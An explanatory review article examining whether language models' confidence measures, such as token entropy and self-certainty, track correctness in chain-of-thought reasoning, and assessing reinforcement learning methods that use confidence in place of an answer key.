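# Whether model confidence tracks correctness in chain-of-thought reasoning

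## How a model's confidence in its reasoning is measured

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Before each token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure then draws one. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. For example, if the question is how many pens Ana has left after buying three packs of twelve and giving away ten, the model might write 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 10 = 26, then answer 26. Researchers call the steps and answer together a trace.

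The standard way to improve a model's reasoning is to have it write many reasoning traces, check their answers against an answer key, and train it to make traces like the correct ones more probable. Answer keys are expensive, and many tasks have none, so several groups have instead reinforced the traces that the model produced with high confidence. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, call this reinforcement learning from internal feedback, and call their own version Intuitor. The approach assumes that confident reasoning is more often right. Testing that assumption requires a measure of confidence, and researchers use at least six, which can rank the same two traces in opposite orders.

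### The next-token distribution

At each position, the network produces a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results sum to one. The resulting next-token distribution, p, depends on the question and everything the model has written so far. The probability of a whole trace is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

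How p relates to the truth depends on the model's training. A base model has only learned to predict the next token across a large body of text. An instruction-tuned model has had further supervised training on questions paired with good answers. A reasoning-trained model has also had reinforcement learning, which usually favours traces with right answers. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, point out that nothing in a base model's training explicitly ties its predictions to correctness.

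A model can behave very differently before and after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba, solved 0.2% of the grade-school word problems in the GSM8K benchmark when Zhao and colleagues prompted it as a chat assistant, and much of its output was repetitive nonsense. After reinforcement learning with an answer key, it solved about 75%.

### Four measures from token probabilities

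Token entropy measures how spread out p is:

H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log N, when all N tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Researchers score a trace by averaging the entropy over its tokens and flipping the sign, so that a higher score means more confidence. The average doesn't show where in the trace the uncertainty occurs, so a trace with a few very uncertain tokens (called forking tokens in some papers) can score the same as one with mild uncertainty throughout.

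Self-certainty, the reward in Intuitor, comes from *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025), a paper by Kang, Zhao and Song on picking the best of several answers. It is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here the two are p and the uniform distribution U, in which every token is equally likely:

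KL(U ‖ p) = −log N − (1/N) Σ log p(v)

The score of a trace is again the average over its tokens, though *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) averages over single sentences, to choose the next step of reasoning from several candidates. Self-certainty is zero when p is uniform and has no upper limit. The order of the two distributions matters more than it looks. Swapped round, KL(p ‖ U) equals log N − H(p), which would rank positions exactly as entropy does. With U in front, every token in the vocabulary counts equally, however improbable, so the score mostly reflects how close to zero the model puts the thousands of tokens it has no use for. (Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, print the expanded formula with both signs reversed; the values they report behave as the correct formula would.)

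Kang, Zhao and Song also tried replacing the uniform distribution U with the frequencies at which tokens actually occur. This variant picked answers about as well as the original on MATH, a set of competition problems, but noticeably worse on GSM8K, so they kept U.

The average log-probability of a trace looks only at the tokens that the sampler drew:

(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ)

The log-probability of a trace is computed from log p(yₜ) at each position t, where yₜ is the token at that position and p is the model's distribution over possible next tokens. Jin and colleagues call this trajectory entropy, a confusing name because the quantity depends on which tokens were drawn and entropy does not. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) takes the exponential of the same quantity and calls it response probability, which ranks traces identically. The average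 of −log p(yₜ) over many draws from p approaches the entropy at that position, so the negative log-probability of one trace is a noisy estimate of its entropy.

The last of the four measures is the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely. Jin and colleagues call it probability disparity.

These measures can disagree even when the vocabulary has only four words. Suppose the model gives the words probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 at one position, and 0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0001 and 0.0001 at another.

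| Measure | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0001, 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token entropy (lower is more confident) | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Self-certainty (higher is more confident) | 2.08 | 3.57 |
| Log-probability of the likeliest word | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Gap between the top two | 0.96 | 0 |

At the first position the model gives nearly all the probability to one word, and at the second it splits nearly all of it evenly between two. The first position is more confident by entropy, log-probability and the gap, but self-certainty is much higher at the second because the two unlikely words there have probabilities of 0.0001 rather than 0.01. Those two words contribute about 3.91 to the total of 3.57, and the two likely words subtract 0.35. Cutting one unlikely word's probability by a factor of a hundred adds 1.15 to self-certainty in this example and lowers entropy slightly. Nearly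 every token in a real vocabulary is unlikely, so the effect should if anything be stronger there.

Many researchers cannot see the whole distribution. According to *Certainty but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek returned only the 20 most probable tokens to outside users at the time. That paper groups the remaining tokens into a single "other" token, which probably makes its entropy values slightly too low. The cutoff affects self-certainty more, because the missing tokens dominate that measure. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of self-certainty that averages over only the top 20 tokens. It also adds a "logit gap" between the first token and the twentieth, which is easy to confuse with the gap between the top two. Measures with the same name may therefore not be comparable across papers.

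### Confidence in the answer

Two more measures concern the final answer and leave the wording of the trace aside. Answer entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over final answers a, given the question q and the reasoning c written so far:

H(A | q, c) = −Σ p(a | q, c) log p(a | q, c)

The entropy of a model's final answer can't be computed directly, because the model would have to finish its reasoning in every possible way. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues estimate it by stopping a trace at a checkpoint, letting the model continue from there 16 times, and counting the answers. If 12 continuations of the pen problem end in 26 and four skip the subtraction and end in 36, the estimate is 0.56 nats. If all 16 end in 36, the estimate is zero, and the model is certain of a wrong answer. Using 16 samples also biases the estimate and caps it at log 16, or 2.77 nats. The team reran some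 models with 32 continuations on 100 GSM8K questions and found the same qualitative pattern. Sampling is slow, and their experiments took on the order of a thousand GPU-hours. This is probably one reason training methods tend to prefer measures that need no computation beyond generating each token.

Some researchers take falling answer entropy along a trace as a sign of progress. Semantic entropy is a related measure, calculated over complete responses after grouping those that mean the same thing. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) use it in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, along with a measure of how often the answer changes when they reword the question.

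Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports when asked. The wording of the request varies. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025) uses one prompt that asks for a score between 0 and 1 next to the answer, and another that shows the model two of its own answers and asks which it is more confident about. Bao and colleagues ask for a number from 0 to 100, or for one of five phrases from "very sure" to "very unsure". Taubenfeld and colleagues put the request after the finished trace so that it cannot alter the reasoning, which adds only about 20 input tokens. They also test a hybrid called P(True), in which the prompt asks for a 0 or a 1 and the score is the probability the model assigns to the token 1, whichever token it would write.

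### Testing the link with correctness

The tests in this literature mostly measure separation, which is how reliably right traces score higher than wrong ones. The most common statistic is the area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right trace has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect separation, and anything below 0.5 means that the model tends to be more confident in wrong traces.

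Rank-biserial correlation is twice the AUC minus one, which puts the same information on a scale from −1 to 1. An AUC of 0.62 corresponds to 0.24. Jin and colleagues report it alongside the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether one set of scores tends to exceed another. Zhao and colleagues run the same test and report an effect size with a p-value. The effect size is more informative because, with enough traces, even a tiny difference yields a very small p-value.

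When the target is a matter of degree, researchers use a rank correlation such as Spearman's, which measures how closely two orderings agree. Bao and colleagues define a question's difficulty as the share of other models that get it wrong. Across two sets of competition mathematics problems, difficulty had a Spearman correlation of about 0.25 with mean token entropy and about 0.51 with semantic entropy.

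A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Both metrics need confidence on a probability scale, so they apply directly to stated confidence, but entropy and self-certainty must be rescaled first. A confidence measure can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it gives 0.52 to every right answer and 0.51 to every wrong one.

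### Between questions and within a question

All of these statistics can be ambiguous about what they compare. Confidence may be higher on questions that the model tends to get right (a between-question link), or the more confident of several traces for the same question may be the correct ones (a within-question link). A measure can show a strong link of one kind without showing the other.

Zhou and colleagues give an example in which confidence separates right from wrong answers across questions but not within them. A model answers two questions ten times each. On the easy question, nine answers are right and all ten have a confidence of 1. On the hard question, one answer is right and all ten have a confidence of 0. Pooling the answers gives ten right and ten wrong, which form 100 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 81 pairs, the wrong answer in one, and 18 are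 ties. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.9. Within each question, however, the scores are identical, so the AUC is 0.5. Taubenfeld and colleagues make a similar point about calibration. A model is perfectly calibrated if it gives 0.95 to every answer on questions it solves 95% of the time and 0.05 to every answer on questions it solves 5% of the time, but these scores can't help choose among its answers to the same question.

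Zhou and colleagues ran five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They paired right answers with wrong ones and compared pairs from the same question with pairs from different questions. Their logit gap, a measure of confidence, had an AUC of 0.583 for pairs from the same question and 0.801 for pairs from different questions. The AUC for all pairs together was 0.799, which almost entirely reflects the link between confidence and correctness across questions, because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions. The usual remedy is to compute the AUC for each question separately and average the results. This excludes questions the model always or never solves, which left Zhou and colleagues with 865 of 1,290 combinations of model and question.

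This affects how to read two of the tests above. Zhao and colleagues compare the self-certainty of right and wrong answers on 500 MATH problems. Their evaluations used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token and so gives one answer per problem, which means the comparison appears to be entirely between questions. Jin and colleagues sampled eight programs for each coding problem but pooled them, and across a few hundred problems nearly every pair of a right and a wrong program comes from different problems.

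Taubenfeld and colleagues tested whether the distinction between calibration and within-question separation matters in practice. They had nine models sample several answers per question and vote, weighting each vote by confidence. Of the four methods they tried, asking the model for a bare 0 or 1 gave the best calibration, with an error of 0.005 after rescaling. But it was the worst at separating answers to the same question, with 52.2% of pairs in the right order. It was also the least useful for voting, cutting the number of samples needed to match a plain majority vote by just 10%. P(True) had six times the calibration error, but it put 62.3% of pairs in the right order and cut the number of samples by 46%.

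*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares attempts at different questions only when the questions are equally hard, judged by how many of three other models solved them. Its estimator beat stated confidence by 0.08 in AUC over all attempts and by 0.05 with difficulty fixed, so more than a third of its lead came from identifying which questions were hard.

The choice of measure also matters within questions. For Qwen3-8B, Zhou and colleagues found a within-question AUC of 0.672 with their version of self-certainty and 0.499 with negative entropy, on the same traces. On a small Gemma model, the two measures did about equally well.

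### Rewards and scoring within a group

Training has use only for the within-question link, and the reason lies in how the common algorithm turns rewards into updates. A verified reward comes from an outside check: 1 if the answer matches the key or the program passes its tests, 0 otherwise. A confidence reward comes from the model's own probabilities, for example the self-certainty of the trace. Either kind can feed Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. For each question GRPO samples a group of traces, seven in Intuitor's main runs and 16 in those of Jin and colleagues, and gives trace i with reward uᵢ the score

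Aᵢ = (uᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training then makes traces with positive scores more likely and traces with negative scores less likely. A limit on how far each update can go and a penalty for drifting from the starting model keep the steps small.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through a group of five traces, three right and two wrong. The verified rewards have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.49, so after normalization each right trace scores about +0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22. If self-certainty replaced the verified reward on an easy question, all five traces might have values five nats above the model's average. The extra five nats would also raise the group's mean by five, so they would cancel when the mean is subtracted. The normalized scores therefore lose any information the measure carries about which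 questions are hard. In the two-question example of Zhou and colleagues, every trace would sit exactly at its group's mean, so a measure with a pooled AUC of 0.9 would give the model no training signal.

Some versions of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation, but the cancellation still holds because they subtract the mean. The division rescales the remaining differences, so five traces with self-certainties of 24.00, 24.01, 24.02, 24.03 and 24.04 receive exactly the same scores as five with 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two traces in a group, these scores depend only on which reward was larger.

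Dividing rewards by their standard deviation is harmless when the differences between them are real. When noisy rewards lie close together, the division amplifies the noise, according to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025). In its experiments with a learned, noisy reward, dropping the division improved both the quality and the variety of the outputs. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related bound, that the minimum noise in the update for a question grows in inverse proportion to the variance of its rewards. Confidence rewards seem exposed to this problem, since a within-question AUC of around 0.6 means that much of the difference in confidence between two traces is unrelated to which one is right.

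Verified and confidence rewards also differ in which questions update the model. With a verified reward, a group of traces that are all right or all wrong contributes nothing, because every trace gets the same score. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the size of the update as the group's disagreement, which is greatest when half the traces are right. Self-certainty almost always varies a little between traces, so a confidence reward gives them different scores on almost every question. If all seven traces for a problem are wrong, GRPO with self-certainty still reinforces the most confident one.

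## The view that confidence can stand in for an answer key

Researchers first used confidence to judge a model's finished answers. Zhao and colleagues, who built Intuitor, draw on two such results. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used semantic entropy to detect hallucinations. Kang, Zhao and Song used self-certainty to pick the best of several answers, and it was reportedly the only confidence measure they tried that became more useful as the number of candidates grew. If confidence can be used to pick the best of many answers, a reinforcement learning algorithm can also use it to decide which answers to reinforce during training.

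In the spring of 2025, several groups trained models using confidence in place of an answer key. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to lower their semantic entropy in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded low token entropy in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* and named their method RENT. The general idea predates today's language models. Prabhudesai and colleagues point to 2004 work on semi-supervised learning and to Tent, a 2020 method that adapted trained networks to unfamiliar data by making their predictions on that data more certain.

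### Why raising confidence could raise accuracy

A model trained on a great deal of mathematics already gives substantial probability to correct solutions, but not enough to produce one every time. Training on confidence shifts probability towards the model's high-confidence traces. If those traces are more often right, accuracy rises even though the model has learned no new mathematics. Researchers call this sharpening.

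Zhao and colleagues train the model to maximise its average reward u, minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting one. For a fixed reward, this objective has a well-known solution. If π₀(o | q) is the starting probability of trace o for question q, the best trained model is

π(o | q) ∝ π₀(o | q) · exp(u(q, o) / β)

If the reward is the trace's own log-probability under the starting model, the formula becomes π₀ raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled to sum to one. This shifts probability toward the traces that were already most likely. Suppose that for the pen problem a model writes only two traces, one ending in 26 (right) with probability 0.6 and one ending in 36 with probability 0.4. The right trace rises to 0.69 with β = 1 and to 0.84 with β = 1/3, without anyone supplying the answer. If the starting probabilities are swapped, the same training lowers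 the right trace from 0.4 to 0.31 with β = 1 and to 0.16 with β = 1/3.

The formula is only a guide to the real methods. Intuitor uses self-certainty, recomputes it as the model changes, and passes it through GRPO's scoring within groups. (Zhao and colleagues did try the plain log-probability as a reward, and the model learned to write ever shorter answers.)

They also suggest a less mechanical way for the model to become more confident, which is to write out more of its reasoning. Once 3 × 12 = 36 is on the page, the final 26 is much more predictable than it would be straight after the question. Their models did change in this direction. On MATH, the 3B model (about three billion parameters) wrote longer solutions when trained with Intuitor than with verified rewards. Models trained on code first stopped producing invalid programs and later began to plan in words before coding, though the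 team observed the planning on only ten questions.

Proponents of the sharpening argument accept that it holds only under certain conditions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most general statement of them. As Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) summarise it in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, the model must already place useful probability on good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the questions at hand. The pen example fails the second condition when 36 is the more likely answer. It fails the first if the right trace starts with a probability of 0.001, because sharpening then nearly eliminates it.

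Agarwal and colleagues tried three ways of lowering entropy, including fine-tuning the model on its own unlabelled outputs to reduce token entropy directly and using negative entropy as the only reward in reinforcement learning. With the reinforcement learning method, Qwen-7B matched or outperformed models trained with the related algorithms GRPO and RLOO on 60,000 labelled examples.

The remaining method involves no training. It lowers entropy by adjusting the model's raw scores during generation. With this adjustment, Qwen-32B matched or beat GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, on SciCode, a difficult scientific programming benchmark. The method was also three times as efficient as voting over many samples or repeatedly revising one answer. This is probably the clearest support for sharpening, because the model's parameters did not change, so it cannot have learned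 anything.

### What models gained without an answer key

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, with Intuitor and with GRPO on verified rewards, using the same settings for both. Each run made about one pass through the 7,500 training problems in MATH. On MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, accuracy rose from 54.4% to 61.2% with Intuitor, which doesn't use the answers, and to 63.6% with verified rewards, so the model solved 12 more problems when it was trained with the answers.

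The results on code were more surprising. Neither model had seen a programming problem in this training, yet on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming tasks, the Intuitor model rose from 9.3% to 15.3% while the model trained with verified rewards fell to 8.5%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that self-certainty is measured on every token of the reasoning, while an answer key checks only the final answer.

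They repeated the comparison on other models, with these results (all percentages):

| Model | MATH: start | MATH: verified reward | MATH: self-certainty | LiveCodeBench: start | LiveCodeBench: verified reward | LiveCodeBench: self-certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 2.6 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
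| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 22.0 | 29.6 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 49.4 | 47.6 | 10.6 | 12.7 | 13.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The mathematics result is well supported, with self-certainty finishing within three points of the answer key on all six models and slightly ahead on the largest. The advantage in code does not hold up, because it is clear only for the two smallest Qwen models, and elsewhere the two rewards finish within a point of each other.

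For the 3B model, the code result also depends heavily on the drift penalty β. LiveCodeBench accuracy was 8.1% with no penalty, which is below the starting score, and 9.0%, 15.3% and 13.0% with penalties of 0.0001, 0.005 and 0.01. MATH500 accuracy stayed between 59.8% and 61.8%. The headline figure of 15.3% comes from the best of the four settings, and Zhao and colleagues report no similar sweep for verified rewards. The evidence for better transfer to code is therefore much weaker than the evidence for near-parity in mathematics.

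Another way to do without an answer key is to treat the most common answer in each group as correct. On the 3B model, this plurality vote scored 63.6% on MATH500, the same as verified rewards, though it did no better than verified rewards on code (8.6%). Voting is itself a kind of confidence reward, since it rewards agreement among the model's samples. So even among methods that use no answer key, self-certainty was not the best on the subject it trained on.

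Confidence may still be useful when an answer key is available. When Zhao and colleagues trained the 3B model for one pass on self-certainty and another on verified rewards, it reached 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes on verified rewards. Averaging the two signals in a single run did not help.

Prabhudesai and colleagues used RENT to train six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. RENT's reward covers the whole trace, although they found that confidence on late tokens tracked accuracy better than confidence on early ones. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH500, 83 problems from the AMC (an American high-school competition), 30 from the AIME (its harder follow-up), and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Scores rose by an average of 5.7 points across all 30 combinations of model and benchmark. One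 of the largest gains was on AIME, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 11.0% to 27.0%.

In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the most extreme result. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, for ten steps to lower its token entropy on a single problem. Its MATH500 accuracy rose from 53.0% to 78.8%, and its average over six benchmarks of mathematics, logic and code rose from 29.2% to 51.1%. That average equals that of the best reinforcement learning model they listed, which had trained on 129,000 examples.

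Two details make this less surprising. Gao and colleagues chose a problem that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others, and finding such a problem requires an answer key. The problem they print is to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. Its listed answer is 12.8 miles per hour, but the correct value is about 12.7, so some of the model's apparent inconsistency may have been due to rounding.

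The reported scores are also peaks. Average scores differed by as much as a factor of two between random seeds with identical settings, and the team favoured a training temperature of 0.5 partly because its wide spread gave higher peaks. The 51.1% is closer to the result of a good run than to what someone should expect from a single run.

### How much of the gain is formatting

Some of these models could barely produce an answer in the expected form before training, so a method that taught them only the form would show very large gains. This is the most serious objection to the results above.

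The starting scores in the Intuitor experiments suggest that part of the measured gain came from models learning to give answers the grading software could read. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but before training it already solved 9.0% of MATH500, which is harder. Qwen3-14B rose from 48.0% to 86.4% on GSM8K and from 79.4% to 83.4% on MATH500. Weak arithmetic doesn't explain why both models started lower on the easier benchmark. Zhao and colleagues also noticed that the 7B model, before training, would solve the problem it was given and go straight on to an unrelated one, which probably interfered with extracting the final answer.

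The same thing happens with code. In one example, the 3B model returned the template's placeholder comment instead of a program through the first 20 training steps, attempted a solution at step 30, and got it right at step 40. Some of the rise in LiveCodeBench scores must come from the model starting to write programs at all.

MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, largely avoids the problem in the Intuitor experiments. Zhao and colleagues kept the benchmark's own prompt instead of the chat format, and the untrained models did respectably. Intuitor added 1.3 points to the 1.5B model's score, 0.2 to the 3B model's and between 1.6 and 1.8 to those of the larger Qwen models. Verified rewards added 2.6 points to the 3B model's score. MMLU-Pro covers much more than mathematics, so Intuitor's gains may be small partly because the training didn't transfer, but they also suggest that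 the chat format accounts for a lot of the larger gains on other benchmarks.

Formatting and sharpening are compatible explanations. A base model writes a well-formed answer some of the time, and well-formed answers probably have higher confidence than rambling ones, so a confidence reward makes them more common. The reward seems not to help when there is nothing to sharpen. Llama-3.2-3B-Base began near zero and stayed there, which Zhao and colleagues think was likely because it was not aligned with the chat template. A formatting gain is useful to someone who just wants a better model, but it is poor evidence that confident reasoning is more often correct.

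Separating the two requires a run that rewards formatting alone. Prabhudesai and colleagues did this for all six of their models, giving a trace 1 if its answer was in the right format and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the same 30 combinations, this added 2.8 points, which is about half of RENT's gain. RENT still did better in 25 of the 30 cases, by 2.9 points on average. They also compared several label-free rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (again in percentages):

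| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 |
| Correct format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 |
| Random, 0 or 1 | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 |
| Majority vote | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 |
| Low token entropy (RENT) | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 |

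Random rewards are a useful control because every trace in a group has the same chance of getting a 1. The pushes on any one trace average out to zero, so a gain has to come from some side effect of training. Random rewards finished within half a point of the format reward on every benchmark. On MATH500, they added 1.2 points, while RENT added 6.1. This suggests that almost any training of this kind tidies up the model's answers a little, and that confidence rewards add something further.

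RENT has the best average in the table, but its lead over majority voting comes entirely from the 30 AIME problems. Intuitor clearly beats the format reward on AMC and AIME, leads by under two points on GSM8K and MATH500, and has no lead on GPQA.

Zhao and colleagues also ran the random-reward control, on the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, but their model's output degenerated badly. The starting model is the most likely reason the results differ. A few random updates hardly change the stable behaviour of an instruction-tuned model, but a base model is much easier to disrupt. Zhao and colleagues also used a learning rate at least three times as high. Their control shows that Intuitor's gains depend on the reward and don't come from training alone. It doesn't rule out the formatting objection, though, because a reward that favours tidy answers would also beat a random one.

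RENT's three-point gain over the format reward needs qualifying. Except on GSM8K, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on the same problems they tested on. They never showed the model the answers, so this is a legitimate way to adapt a model to a set of questions, but it gives little evidence about questions the model hasn't practised. On GSM8K, where training and test problems were separate, RENT beat the format reward by 9.9 points on Mistral-7B, but by one point at most on the other five models, and it was slightly behind on three of those. Some had little room to improve, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did have room and only went from 74.5% to 74.8%.

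Sampling temperature also complicates the results. Temperature divides the raw scores before the softmax, so a low value concentrates the probabilities, much as sharpening does. Prabhudesai and colleagues list a validation temperature of 0.8, at which an untrained model will sometimes make mistakes because the sampler drew an unlikely token. Training that lowers entropy removes some of those mistakes, but so would lowering the temperature. The paper reports no greedy-decoding baseline to show how much of the gain is possible without training. Gao and colleagues found that their entropy-trained models did worse as the evaluation temperature rose.

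The same worry doesn't apply to Intuitor, because Zhao and colleagues evaluated with greedy decoding throughout.

Gao and colleagues' results on other models fit the formatting explanation well. Their method raised the average score of the base model specialised in mathematics by 21.9 points and that of the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B base model by 5.6. It lowered the average for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by half a point, and for SimpleRL-Zoo, which had already been trained by reinforcement learning with verified rewards, by 4.8. Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.1 points on average but fell from 49.0% to 42.6% on MATH500. Gao and colleagues suggest that a model's existing reasoning ability limits how much entropy minimization can help, and they describe the method as a way of shaping the model's distribution rather than a form of learning. That may be right, but the instruction-tuned model was much stronger than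 both Qwen base models and did not improve.

RENT gained 6.1 points on MATH500 with the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The results needn't conflict, because RENT used reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own 500 problems, while Gao and colleagues used one problem from elsewhere. But the gain on instruction-tuned models seems to depend on which problems the model trains on.

Two less conspicuous results in the Intuitor experiments may be the best evidence that the gains don't come from formatting alone. Zhao and colleagues took Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which had both already had instruction training, trained them on MATH's training problems, and tested them on other problems with greedy decoding. With self-certainty as the reward, Llama improved by 4.0 points and OLMo-2 by 7.0, compared with 5.8 and 7.2 with verified rewards. Without a format-only run on either model,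 we can't tell how many of those points came from better reasoning, but self-certainty improved OLMo-2 nearly as much as the answer key did.

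## The view that confidence tracks correctness only under some conditions

Sharpening works only if a model's more confident traces are more often right. Groups that train on confidence mostly check this by seeing whether accuracy rises after training. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues ask why it should be true. A model's entropy depends only on its own probabilities, while the right answer doesn't depend on the model, so entropy could easily fail to track correctness.

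Proponents of this view start from a pattern that several groups have reported, in which answer entropy falls as good reasoning proceeds. In *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, Guo (2025) had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B solve the MATH problems, then fed each solution, one step at a time, to a third model, Qwen3-8B. After every step, Guo measured the answer's entropy, meaning how uncertain Qwen3-8B was about the answer's tokens. In correct solutions, this entropy fell steadily. In incorrect solutions, it stayed flat or rose in the subjects that Qwen2.5-32B found hard. In the easier subjects, the entropy of incorrect solutions fell but stayed higher than that of correct ones.

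Most of the right and wrong solutions in this comparison seem to come from different problems, so the gap between the curves may partly reflect how hard the problems were. The result also depends on how confidence is measured. When Guo scored confidence by the log-probability of the answer tokens, it did not differ consistently between right and wrong solutions, and it was often higher for the wrong ones.

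*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (Ton, Taufiq and Liu, 2025) uses the information gained at each step to find where a model's reasoning fails, without human annotations of the steps. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues object that this kind of analysis assumes the model is becoming less uncertain about the correct answer, when it may only be becoming more certain of its own answer, which could be wrong.

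### Becoming more certain without becoming more correct

Suppose a model has written the first k tokens of its reasoning, c₁ to cₖ. The fall in answer entropy at step k is

δₖ = H(A | q, c₁…cₖ₋₁) − H(A | q, c₁…cₖ)

This is positive when the new token leaves the model more certain of its answer, whatever that answer is. The gain for the right answer a*, on a log scale, is

Δₖ = log p(a* | q, c₁…cₖ) − log p(a* | q, c₁…cₖ₋₁)

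Δₖ is positive when the new token makes the right answer more probable. Anyone with access to the model can estimate δₖ, but estimating Δₖ also requires an answer key.

Take a question with three possible answers, the first of them right. One step of reasoning could move the model's probabilities in either of these directions:

| | First answer (right) | Second answer | Third answer | Entropy (nats) | Gain for the right answer |
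| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the step | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.08 | |
| After a step towards the second answer | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.61 | −0.98 |
| After a step towards the first answer | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.61 | +0.69 |

Entropy falls by 0.47 nats in both cases, but the right answer's probability drops by more than half in one and doubles in the other. Entropy can't distinguish the two because it depends only on the probabilities, not on which answer each one belongs to.

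Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove a stronger proposition, that a fall in entropy doesn't imply a gain in the right answer's log-probability, even on average. Their counterexample has two possible answers, each with a starting probability of 0.5. The model writes one of two tokens with equal probability. One token raises the right answer's probability to 0.9 and the other lowers it to 0.1. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats either way, so the model always becomes more confident, but the right answer's log-probability falls by 0.51 nats on average.

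In this counterexample, the right answer's probability still averages 0.5 after the step, the same as before. This average stays the same for any model, because the probability that it will end on a given answer is the average of that probability over every possible next token, weighted by how likely each token is. Reasoning therefore can't raise the right answer's probability above its starting value when averaged over all the traces a model might write. (Reasoning can still beat answering without reasoning first, because that is a different way of using the model.) Traces that move towards the right answer are balanced by traces that move away from it, and confidence is informative if entropy falls more in the traces that move towards it.

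Whether confidence tracks correctness can depend on which answer the model already favours. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the right one has probability 0.75 until the next token moves it to 0.9 or 0.6 with equal probability. Entropy starts at 0.56 nats and becomes 0.33 or 0.67, so it falls exactly when the right answer gains probability. If the right answer instead starts at 0.25 and moves to 0.4 or 0.1, the entropies are the same, but entropy falls exactly when the right answer loses probability. Similarly, sharpening helped on the pen problem if the model already favoured 26 and hurt if it favoured 36.

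### The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption

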